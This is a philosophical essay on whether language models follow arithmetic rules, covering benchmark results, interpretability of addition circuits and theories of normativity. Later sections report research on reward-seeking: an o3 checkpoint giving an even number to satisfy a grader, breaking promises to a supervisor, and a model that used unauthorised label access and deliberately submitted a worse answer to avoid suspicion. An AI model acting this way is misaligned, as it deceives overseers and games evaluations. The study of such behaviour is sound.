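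The model may still have been adding. Luck can't explain 90 correct five-digit sums, so something inside the network must have produced them. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a philosopher's blog post, points out that a model's written reasoning is also output, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. The stated rule also made some difference. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked only for the sum, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers helped it keep its place, since it deleted the right digits in more than 99.9% of steps.

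Barman and colleagues found a similar gap between having a rule and applying it. They gave word problems to ten open models with 135 million to 70 billion weights. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express this as the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then apply its formula to a different story with the same structure. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. Using these formulas, it solved 181 of the new problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when the largest number in each had 13 digits.

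The ten models also answered yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on a line, with the test stated in the prompt. OLMo-2-32B gave the right answer 57.4% of the time, but gave it with sound working only 17.6% of the time.

Written steps matter more in some models than in others. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. The last stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check. Steps written by the version from this stage led to more correct sums than steps written by earlier versions, whichever version gave the answer. Blocking that version's access to its own statements about carries also changed its later predictions more than blocking random statements did. Written steps may therefore guide the answer in one model and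 have little effect on it in another.

### Clocks and pizzas

The clearest accounts of a network's inner workings come from small networks trained on *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods used by networks trained to add on a 59-hour clock.

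Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock method, which treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. They add up to 450°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 90°, which is 3.

The Pizza method instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 225°, and twice 225° is 450°, which again gives 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre. All the pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network only has to detect which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint falls in.

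This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre. The method therefore gives the same result for both pairs, even though one adds up to 8 and the other to 10. The networks get round this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

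Networks of both kinds learned from the same sums and reached perfect accuracy. Small differences in setup were enough to favour one method over the other. A 59-hour clock allows only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, so anyone can check them all, which leaves the sceptic no untested case on which the two networks might disagree. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore doesn't determine which procedure produced it. But Kripke's sceptic asks which *function* Jones means, and these networks compute the same one. Likewise, two people can both mean plus even if one adds on her fingers and the other in columns.

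Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They downloaded the published networks and found that the supposed Clock network arranges its sums in almost the same way as the Pizza network. After training 703 networks of each design, they conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

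An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), takes a different approach. It argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, which combines several partial clues about the answer. Similarly, knowing that a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is enough to identify it as 10. The paper compares Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

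Part of this dispute is factual, such as whether any trained network adds angles. But people who agreed on what each weight does could still disagree about whether two networks use the same algorithm. The algorithms could be the same when described broadly and different when described in detail, and the weights don't determine how detailed the description should be.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and they do it less tidily. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. Given 15 and 93, some parts of the network favour all numbers close to 108. Others favour all even numbers, or all numbers that leave the right remainder when divided by 5 or 10. Together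 they pick out 108, the only number close to 108 that ends in 8. The remainders are represented by waves, called Fourier features, that peak at regular intervals along the number line. A wave of period 2, for example, can peak at every even number.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in four language models. They describe the models as using a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 ends up with the highest total. Switching off the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy mostly on the problems that heuristic covered. When the model made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant heuristics, but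 their combined effect on the right answer's score was too small.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle, which might suggest that it counts around them as on a clock. The researchers confirmed this by transplanting part of the network's internal state from the month question into an unrelated sum, which made the model answer 14. The same 28 neurons help with months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, and switching them all off reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%.

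These findings fit together more easily than their labels suggest, because a neuron that responds to every fifth number is both a heuristic and part of a wave. They also apply to more than one model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the units and tens digits of a sum, like features other researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how they use them.

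None of these mechanisms is the column method that children learn at school. Dalton looked for that method in Olmo-3-7B and could tell from the model's internal state whether a 1 had been carried into a column. If the model used this information as the column method does, changing it should change one digit of the answer in a predictable way. One technique for changing it produced the predicted answer for at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never did. These results gave no good evidence that the model used the carry information to add.

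A network can learn to carry under the right conditions. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of the carry in a small multiplication network whose training problems had a space before each digit of the answer. Dalton knows of no work that has established that models that reason at length before answering use a conventional algorithm of any kind.

### What a mechanism settles

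Knowing the mechanism rules out some hypotheses. Someone who has worked out how a small network adds can check whether any part of it behaves differently once the numbers reach a certain size. The network's past answers could never show this, so knowing the mechanism is an advantage over arguing from past sums, as with Jones.

But inspection can also reveal an ambiguity. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the state for "six months after August", the model became more likely to answer 114 as well as 14. They suggest that the model does not have to represent hundreds when it calculates with months, because the totals are always small. If so, that internal state fits ordinary addition and addition that ignores the hundreds equally well. In that case, the sceptic's alternative arises in a real model, and examining that state more closely would not rule it out.

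A mechanism can also show where an answer went wrong. The model answered incorrectly when asked which month comes twenty months after October. Yet the transplants showed that on month questions like this one, it had often reached the correct total, here 30. This happened in 63% of transplants for the questions it answered incorrectly. The error therefore came in converting 30 to June. But as with the adding machine that never carries, we can call this a *failure* only if we assume that the model was supposed to name the right month.

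The researchers' purpose provides a standard for the version of GPT-2-XL trained on sums. The standard for Llama is less clear, because its basic training rewards it for predicting text, and people sometimes write wrong sums. If people often made the same mistake, the best prediction would not be the correct sum. In either case the standard comes from the people who trained or use the model. Whether the network treats its own errors as errors is a separate question.

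Descriptions of mechanisms are also interpretations. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic covered. Many slightly different heuristics would also pass this test. The researchers acknowledge that they defined the heuristics by patterns that people find easy to recognise, and that the model may use different abstractions.

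One could avoid interpretation by listing every weight and multiplication. But *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* notes that in this sense a language model is always following one complicated rule for turning inputs into outputs. Any answer it gives is therefore correct by that rule.

### Human slips and machine errors

People get long sums wrong too, and nobody concludes that they mean quus. According to the same blog post, teachers don't ask nine-year-olds to multiply six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. OpenAI's o1-mini got 69.2% of such problems right, and most people would lose patience after a few. If people can make mistakes and still understand multiplication, the model's errors alone can't show that it has learned some other function.

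The pattern of errors is more informative than the number of errors. If Qwen3-32B had the same small chance of a slip at every digit, its score of 90% at 5 digits would imply a score of about 48% at 35 digits, since 0.9^7 is about 0.478. It actually scored 39%. By the same reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B should have scored about 25% at 35 digits, but it scored 0%. A steady rate of slips therefore explains Qwen3-32B's decline fairly well, but not Llama-3.1-70B's. It also can't explain why Llama-3.2-1B fell from 94.4% to 0.1% when the numbers became one or two digits longer.

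*AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied errors in the stronger commercial models Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All did poorly on long additions, and two kinds of error accounted for most of their mistakes (62.9% to 92.4%, depending on the model). In one kind, the model carries when the digits in a column add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. These errors largely fit the assumption that each of these borderline columns has the same independent chance *p* of going wrong. A sum with *n* such columns then comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, that is 82% for 10 columns and 36% for 50.

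Errors of this kind look like the slips of someone who knows how to add but sometimes loses concentration. On Warren's theory, they could count as rare departures from a stable disposition. In the other kind of error, the model shifts one number sideways, so the wrong digits line up. The frequency of these errors tends to rise and fall regularly with the length of the numbers, perhaps because the models read digits in chunks. They are more like Smith's mistakes, which recur whenever the same circumstances arise, though the fault here may lie in reading the numbers rather than in adding them.

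We can infer little about the best current systems from these experiments. Newer models have overtaken the three commercial ones in *AI-rithmetic*. Apart from those and o1-mini, the models tested were mostly open ones of modest size, and Barman and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' longer reasoning. The strongest systems of late 2026 prove theorems that had been open problems, so a score of 39% on 35-digit sums doesn't show what networks can do. But outside researchers can't inspect those systems' weights as they can Llama's or Olmo's. When a proof passes a computer check, we know that every step accords with the rules of logic, but we don't know what process inside the network produced the proof.

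## Whether an artificial learner can hold itself to a standard

Suppose a user asks a language model for 68 + 57, and it answers 115. When the user asks it to check, it replies that it forgot to carry the 1, apologises and gives 125. (Current models rarely get such a short sum wrong, but they make and correct similar mistakes on harder problems.) If a person had done this, we would normally say that she had been trying to give the sum all along, and that 115 was a mistake by her own standard. It is much less clear whether the model has a standard of its own or is only held to other people's.

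### Four standards for one sum

115 was a mistake by the standard of the user's request, because she asked for the sum. If she had been preparing a worksheet and asked what a child who never carries would write, 115 would have been the right answer. The developer's intention usually agrees with the request, since developers want their models to be useful, but the two conflict if the user asks for something the developer forbids.

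The training signal, meaning whatever feedback changed the model's weights, involves more than one standard. The first stage rewards accurate prediction of text, so it would favour 115 wherever people usually wrote 115. In later stages, people rate the model's answers or a program checks them. The program would mark 115 wrong, but a hurried rater might not. Training has usually finished by the time a user asks a question, so we can only say what feedback the answer would have received.

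Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a case in which two standards openly conflicted. They asked a version of OpenAI's model o3, saved late in a training run, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. This answer was a mistake by the standard of the request, though it met the grader's.

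Changing the training signal can also change what counts as a mistake. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay a bank. Its programmer then retrains it to minimise the money lost through its misjudgements. It now predicts default less accurately, but it isn't making more mistakes if its "yes" now means that a loan is safe from *costly* default. Finally, the programmer trains it on the bank's overall finances, and nobody knows anymore what it is looking for.

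One could say that a program assessing loan applications is looking for loans that will improve the bank's finances. Cappelen and Dever compare it to a human adviser hired for that purpose. If he said that this was the feature he looked for in an application, we would think he was holding something back. The bank's goal explains why he uses his rule, but we can't tell from the goal what the rule is. Similarly, the rewards a model received may explain why it has a procedure for adding, without being the standard the procedure has to meet.

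The answer 115 was a mistake by the model's own standard only if the model was aiming at the sum, and none of the other standards can show that it was.

### Regular use and acquired functions

Dispositionalists have an advantage with the model that they lack with Jones, because researchers can restart it and ask for 68 + 57 a thousand times. A language model gives each possible continuation a probability, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If 125 has a probability of 97% and 115 has 2%, about one answer in fifty will be 115, and on Warren's theory this could count as a rare departure from a stable disposition. If the developer switches off the random choice, the model will always output 125. But Guardo could ask why its answers at that setting should be the standard for its answers at other settings. Warren's appeal to evolution doesn't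 help here, because an engineer chose the model's settings.

In *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, Janović and Babič (2026) apply Horwich's theory to chatbots. They distinguish following a rule *explicitly*, which requires knowing that it is the right rule, from following it *implicitly*, without that knowledge. For Horwich, implicit rule-following requires that an "ideal law" govern how the speaker uses a word. The law is ideal in that real speakers depart from it when something interferes. Speakers don't have to state the law, understand it, or decide to obey it.

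A language model seems to meet this condition. Its training has exposed it to an enormous range of sentences, and it uses most words much as other speakers do. Horwich denies that meaning is normative in itself, so on his view the model doesn't need commitments or a sense of obligation. But Janović and Babič doubt that this makes it a rule-follower, because a bee's dance is lawful too. They look for the difference in self-correction, which Horwich considered as a further condition but doubted was necessary. They conclude that chatbots make it easier to imagine that regular use is enough for meaning, but don't simply confirm a theory like his.

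Millikan's theory would allow an answer to be a mistake no matter how often a network gives it. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. The neurons that help it add are there because they helped it produce right answers, so when they produce a wrong one, such as 115, they arguably fail at what they are for, even if nobody notices.

Training differs from natural selection because it usually adjusts one network instead of selecting among many that reproduce. That may not matter, because a rat that learns to avoid soap also acquires that purpose within a single life. But the rat's ability to learn evolved, while people designed the network's. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) notes that philosophers who explain representation by function disagree about whether a designed function can replace a biological one.

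They would also have to say what the function is. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at the designers' intentions, whatever corresponds to survival for the system, or the goals of the people and the system taken together. The model's function could then be to give the sum, to give answers that keep it in service, or to help the user get her bill right. Answering 125 usually does all three. If graders regularly passed 115, though, that answer might help keep the model in service. We had the same difficulty with Jones and his teacher.

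Even a definite function would not be enough for the model to *aim* at a standard. Like the hoverfly, the model could fail at its function without treating the failure as a mistake. That is why its revision seems important.

### What a revision shows

The change from 115 to 125 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose again that the model gives 125 with a probability of 97%. If it simply answers afresh when the user asks it to check, it will almost always replace 115 with 125 without comparing the two answers, and it will almost always repeat 125 if that was its first answer. An observer could easily think that it was detecting its errors.

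Revisions are more informative on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose it gives the wrong answer 115 nine times out of ten, but also rejects 115 nine times out of ten when asked to check it. Solving the problem again can't explain the rejections, because the model would usually get 115 again. But it might be reacting to the request to check, which people tend to make when something is wrong. A fair test would express the same doubt about right answers and see whether the model defended them.

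Leighton explains models' apologies by their training. People who rated answers preferred models that admitted their errors, so models learned to produce admissions. In Leighton's example, a model says Sydney is the capital of Australia, then apologises and says Canberra when the user objects. In a new conversation, it may say Sydney again. Leighton concludes that "no genuine revision occurred".

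That seems too strong. A person who could not form new memories might also say Sydney the next day, but she could still have recognised her mistake when someone pointed it out. The restart shows that the correction didn't last, but it doesn't show what happened at the time.

Another reason for doubt, according to Janović and Babič, is that a model can revise its answer only when explicitly prompted. They cite no study of this, and it is no longer true in general. Models that reason at length often check a result and change it before the user sees an answer. A sceptic can attribute this checking to training, since developers reward such models for getting the final answer right. But the origin of the habit doesn't settle whether a learner who now checks is trying to get the answer right. Children also learn to check their sums partly because adults praise them for it.

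In a footnote, Janović and Babič suggest that the correction may have happened in advance, during training, which made the model less likely to break the rules at all. They still see a difference, because a child who learns a norm also learns to react when someone violates it. Looking for that reaction is a better test than prompting. But models do react to violations, for example when they mark other people's homework. The question here is whether they apply the same standard to their own answers when nobody has asked them to.

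A wrong answer can also be intentional. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the woman who told her grandmother 325, the model had to take account of the right answers to avoid them. This is some evidence that a model can represent a standard of correctness while aiming at something else.

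Other experiments test whether models can monitor what happens inside them. In one, the researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. The models showed a limited and very unreliable ability to monitor themselves. Such monitoring would help a model catch its own errors, but it would not by itself explain why the model counted them as errors.

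### Whether a model answers to anyone

Kripke's account is the easiest for the model to satisfy. If the model's answers usually match their own, people can say that it means addition by "plus", and that its answer of 115 was the kind of mistake someone makes when adding. But this gives people a standard for judging the model's answers without showing that the model holds itself to one.

Accounts based on mutual correction require more. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that everything normative in a conversation with a language model comes from people. The person using the model decides whether its output is correct, only she and other people are accountable for it, and it has no practical standing except what they give it. On this view, when the model writes that it forgot to carry, it produces another output for her to assess, and making the model more capable would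 not change this.

According to Fenoglio, a speaker can have commitments only if she belongs to a practice in which people assess one another. Others must be able to challenge and penalise her, and she must bear the consequences when they stop accepting her claims. Fenoglio calls this a matter of position and says that no behaviour could show that a model has such a position. Experiments like Lindsey's do not persuade Fenoglio either, because they reveal causes inside the model but not its standing in a practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

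People may not be the only ones who enforce correctness, even now. If a user writes that 68 + 57 is 115, a model will usually tell her that it is 125, and she will usually change it. Fenoglio could say that this correction counts only because she accepts it, but she could also ignore a neighbour's correction. A more important difference between the neighbour and the model is that she can hold the neighbour to account. If he keeps getting sums wrong, he may lose his reputation or his job as club treasurer. A developer may retrain or withdraw a model that does the same, but it is unclear whether the model loses anything.

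Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguished *conforming* to norms from *participating* in them. Participants can appeal to a norm when someone challenges them, and can dispute whether it applies or whether anyone should accept it. Schlangen thought that the systems of the time could only conform, and added that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it says. Models now produce such appeals and objections fluently, so someone who still denies that they participate has to rely mainly on the point about consequences, or argue that the appeals and objections are not genuine.

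Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends the original article's view that models conform to patterns of inference without responding to them as norms. A child's teachers treat her as committed to what she says and expect her to answer for it, whereas training only adjusts a model until it reproduces statistical patterns. Sambrotta therefore calls a chatbot's statements "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions although there is no agent to take on the commitments that assertions involve.

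The appeal to statistics is the weaker part of this argument. A program that checks sums rewards a model for being right, not for choosing words that commonly occur together. And we could describe a person's brain as firing neurons without showing that she has no commitments. For Sellars, too, a child's training starts with conditioning and only later leads to criticism of what she and others say. Sambrotta could reply that models only simulate such criticism because they have no commitments of their own, but then the argument depends on whether models have commitments, not on how they learned.

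Leighton takes a more moderate position. A *norm-sensitive* system follows the patterns that norms require and adjusts when someone points out a violation. If a model describes the Eiffel Tower and the user explains that she meant Paris, Texas, it apologises and describes the right town. Leighton accepts that such a reply genuinely contributes to a conversation. A *norm-responsible* agent also recognises that norms bind it, and treats its claims as commitments that it has to defend or withdraw.

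Leighton thinks that models entirely lack this responsibility, and that neither longer reasoning nor memory provides it. A model may conclude through reasoning that an action is right, then conclude in a new conversation that it is wrong, without any pressure to reconcile the two. Even if it can look up what it said before, retrieving a claim isn't the same as taking responsibility for it.

Leighton says that this is not an engineering deficiency that better training will overcome, but also that the argument concerns current designs, not what artificial systems could ever do. These statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose engineers built a system that identified its earlier answers as its own across many conversations, let them constrain what it said next, and took responsibility for resolving any conflicts. That system would meet Leighton's conditions.

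Leighton argues more broadly that how we judge a model depends on our theory of meaning. For example, a philosopher who thinks meaning requires an intention to communicate will say that the model means nothing by "125", while one who looks only at how people use and correct the answer may disagree. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) similarly trace disputes about models to deep disagreements about language and cognition. People can therefore agree about what a model does but disagree about whether it speaks. This doesn't make the theories equally good. If Brandom is wrong about what makes something a mistake, anyone who relies on his theory to judge the model may be wrong about the model too.

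Leighton is more convincing about practical questions, many of which can be answered without a theory of meaning. If a model adds up a bill wrongly, the people who developed, deployed or relied on it are responsible.

### Taking 125 to fit

A non-reductionist such as Boghossian would ask whether the rule for addition is the model's *reason* for answering 125. Unlike a calculator, the model can state the rule and cite it when someone challenges the answer. But some models write down steps that lead to a different number from the one they give, so a model can cite a rule that played no part in its answer.

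Ginsborg's account requires the model to take 125 to be appropriate to earlier uses of "+", but not to have a rule as its reason or to be accountable to anyone. Taking 125 to be appropriate could be a conscious experience or any state that plays the right role in what a learner does.

If the attitude has to be conscious, a model without experiences can't have it, however well it adds. A model's statement that 125 "feels right" would be poor evidence of an experience, because the model learned from text in which people often say such things. But consciousness wouldn't be enough. The parrot in Ginsborg's example is presumably conscious, and may enjoy saying "green", but it doesn't take the word to be appropriate. Even if we knew that a model was conscious, we would still have to find out whether it took its answers to be appropriate.

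If a functional role is enough, a learner in the right state would give 125, resist 115, and return to 125 after a slip, even if it could not yet cite a rule. Researchers could search a network for such a state, alter it, and see whether the model stopped rejecting its own errors. But a calculator with a checking routine also rejects 115. If the role involves nothing more, Ginsborg's account becomes a kind of dispositionalism, as Miller suspected it might. To avoid this, defenders of the account would need to explain what else the role involves, without simply repeating that the learner takes its answer to be appropriate.

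Philosophers disagree in a similar way about understanding in general. Sambrotta reports that many think a creature must have conscious awareness to grasp concepts, while some recent writers think conceptual understanding could exist without it.

A language model's probabilities concern what is likely to come next, so they are not themselves a sense of fit. After a page of sums by a child who never carries, a model may give 115 a high probability as the child's next answer, but can mark 115 wrong if asked to mark the page. It separates what it expects from what it classifies as correct, much like a child who keeps objecting to a puppet's predictable mistake. However, the model is marking someone else's answer, so this doesn't show whether it holds its own answers to the same standard.

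### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied which standard a model follows when standards conflict. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is usually hard to detect. If the developer intends the answer 125 and the grader rewards it, a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that does what its developer intends will both answer 125.

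Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't solve the problem, because the model may suspect that it is being tested. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's, but its stated reason was that graders would reward this choice.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one programming style and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They then measured the difference between the copies:

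gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate of double quotes when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy used double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents had to cover both parties because a model that learned only what one party wanted tended to infer that others wanted it too.

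To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

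The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to versions of o3 from successive points in a training run. The run rewarded the model for solving problems and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

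In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
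|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Someone who saw only the 9% might have thought it cared about keeping promises. Such a model might well answer 115 if it believed that its grader's answer key wrongly listed this as the sum of 68 and 57. The answer would be a mistake by the user's and developer's standards, but a success by the standard its behaviour was following.

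These results also help in choosing between possible functions. In training, the sum is usually also the answer that the grader accepts, so past performance fits both "giving the sum" and "giving the answer that the grader accepts". The experiment shows which of these descriptions the model's behaviour follows now. On Millikan's theory, however, the function depends on which one explains why the mechanism is there.

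The grader's approval may be a reward-seeking model's own standard, since the model, unlike a calculator, adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about what counts as success. But Højmark and colleagues measured only whether those beliefs affect what the model does, not whether it would treat misjudging the grader as a mistake, for example by revising its answer when no further reward was available. Their definition of reward-seeking also covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the versions of o3 they tested had not been given the safety training that might have changed the result.

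### Learning from a teacher who can be wrong

A reward-seeking model takes the grader's verdict as final, whereas someone aiming at the correct sum can insist on 125 even if her teacher marks it wrong. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn to do this. His research proposal treats correct behaviour as something to learn from evidence that is never perfect.

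Demski's main example is language. Children hear many mistakes and are sometimes corrected wrongly, but they still learn to tell slips from correct usage. Neither the rules people can state nor their judgements completely define correct usage, though both are good evidence of it. People are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, so they can often correct themselves. Demski contrasts this with the early GPT models, which learned only to imitate text, including its errors. Developers now also reward models for right answers, but the rewards can be wrong too.

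Demski therefore wants a system that treats no feedback as certain. A teacher could label a picture as a cat with 90% confidence, and the system could later decide that the label was wrong. It might learn that someone's feedback is less reliable just before lunch. It should also accept criticism of how it reached an answer, so that a teacher could object to the answer 125 if the system had only guessed it.

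If developers can't state the right standard, they can have the system learn it from people, but then they have to specify how it should learn, and they may get that wrong. If the system learns how to learn, they have to specify how it should do that. Wittgenstein's pupil faces a similar regress with rules for reading rules. Demski proposes a single learner that applies lessons from each level to all the others, rather than a final rule that is beyond correction. People could then criticise any part of the learner, including the part that handles criticism.

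The first attempt at a design uses *quantilizers*. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring few per cent of a range of options that are unlikely to be catastrophic. Because the scoring may be faulty, it doesn't simply choose the option with the highest score. In Demski's version, the system also has to learn the scoring, the range of options and the percentage.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a later post in the series, presents these requirements partly as a way to recover from human errors, including errors in the system's design. But a system that can reinterpret feedback might also explain away valid corrections. Demski accepts this danger and says the system would have to start with trustworthy interpretations and improve from there.

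Such a learner would at least distinguish what is correct from what its teacher approves of, which a reward-seeking model does not seem to do. Kripke's sceptic would still ask what makes its conclusion about correctness the right one, since a teacher's marks on small sums fit quus as well as plus. Demski suggests that the learner should use a preference for simpler hypotheses at nearly every level, together with other information. This resembles Lewis's appeal to naturalness and faces the same questions. It may be enough for engineers, who need a system that continues a rule as people do and don't have to prove that people continue it correctly.

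### What would settle the case

The table applies the accounts to the model that answers 115 and then 125. Some accounts set conditions that researchers could test, but others leave little that could be tested.

| Account | Condition for 115 to be a mistake | Present evidence | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | The model would stably answer 125 if nothing interfered. | Models reliably get short sums right, but many of those tested fail on long ones. | Restart the model many times under different settings. Someone must still justify treating some settings as normal. |
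| Function | Training kept the adding mechanism because it gave sums. | Giving the sum and pleasing the grader often fit the same training history. | Train similar networks with graders that make known errors, and trace which effect preserved the mechanism. |
| Community agreement | People can count the model among those who mean plus, and they would answer 125. | Its answers to ordinary sums usually match theirs. | Compare more answers. This can't show that the model has a standard for itself. |
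| Mutual correction | The model is committed to its answer and accountable for it. | It corrects users and revises its answers, but it bears no clear consequences. | See whether it defends or withdraws its claims across conversations. For Fenoglio, no behaviour would be enough. |
| Irreducible understanding | The model was trying to follow the rule for addition, and the rule can be its reason for an answer. | It can state the rule, but written steps don't always produce the answer. | Change the rule it accepts and see whether its answers change. A non-reductionist may still deny that this amounts to having a reason. |
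| Primitive normativity | The model is disposed to take 125, and not 115, to fit earlier uses of "+". | It can mark an answer wrong even when it expects that answer. | If a functional role is enough, find a state that makes it reject its own usual errors, and alter it. If the attitude must be conscious, no accepted test exists. |
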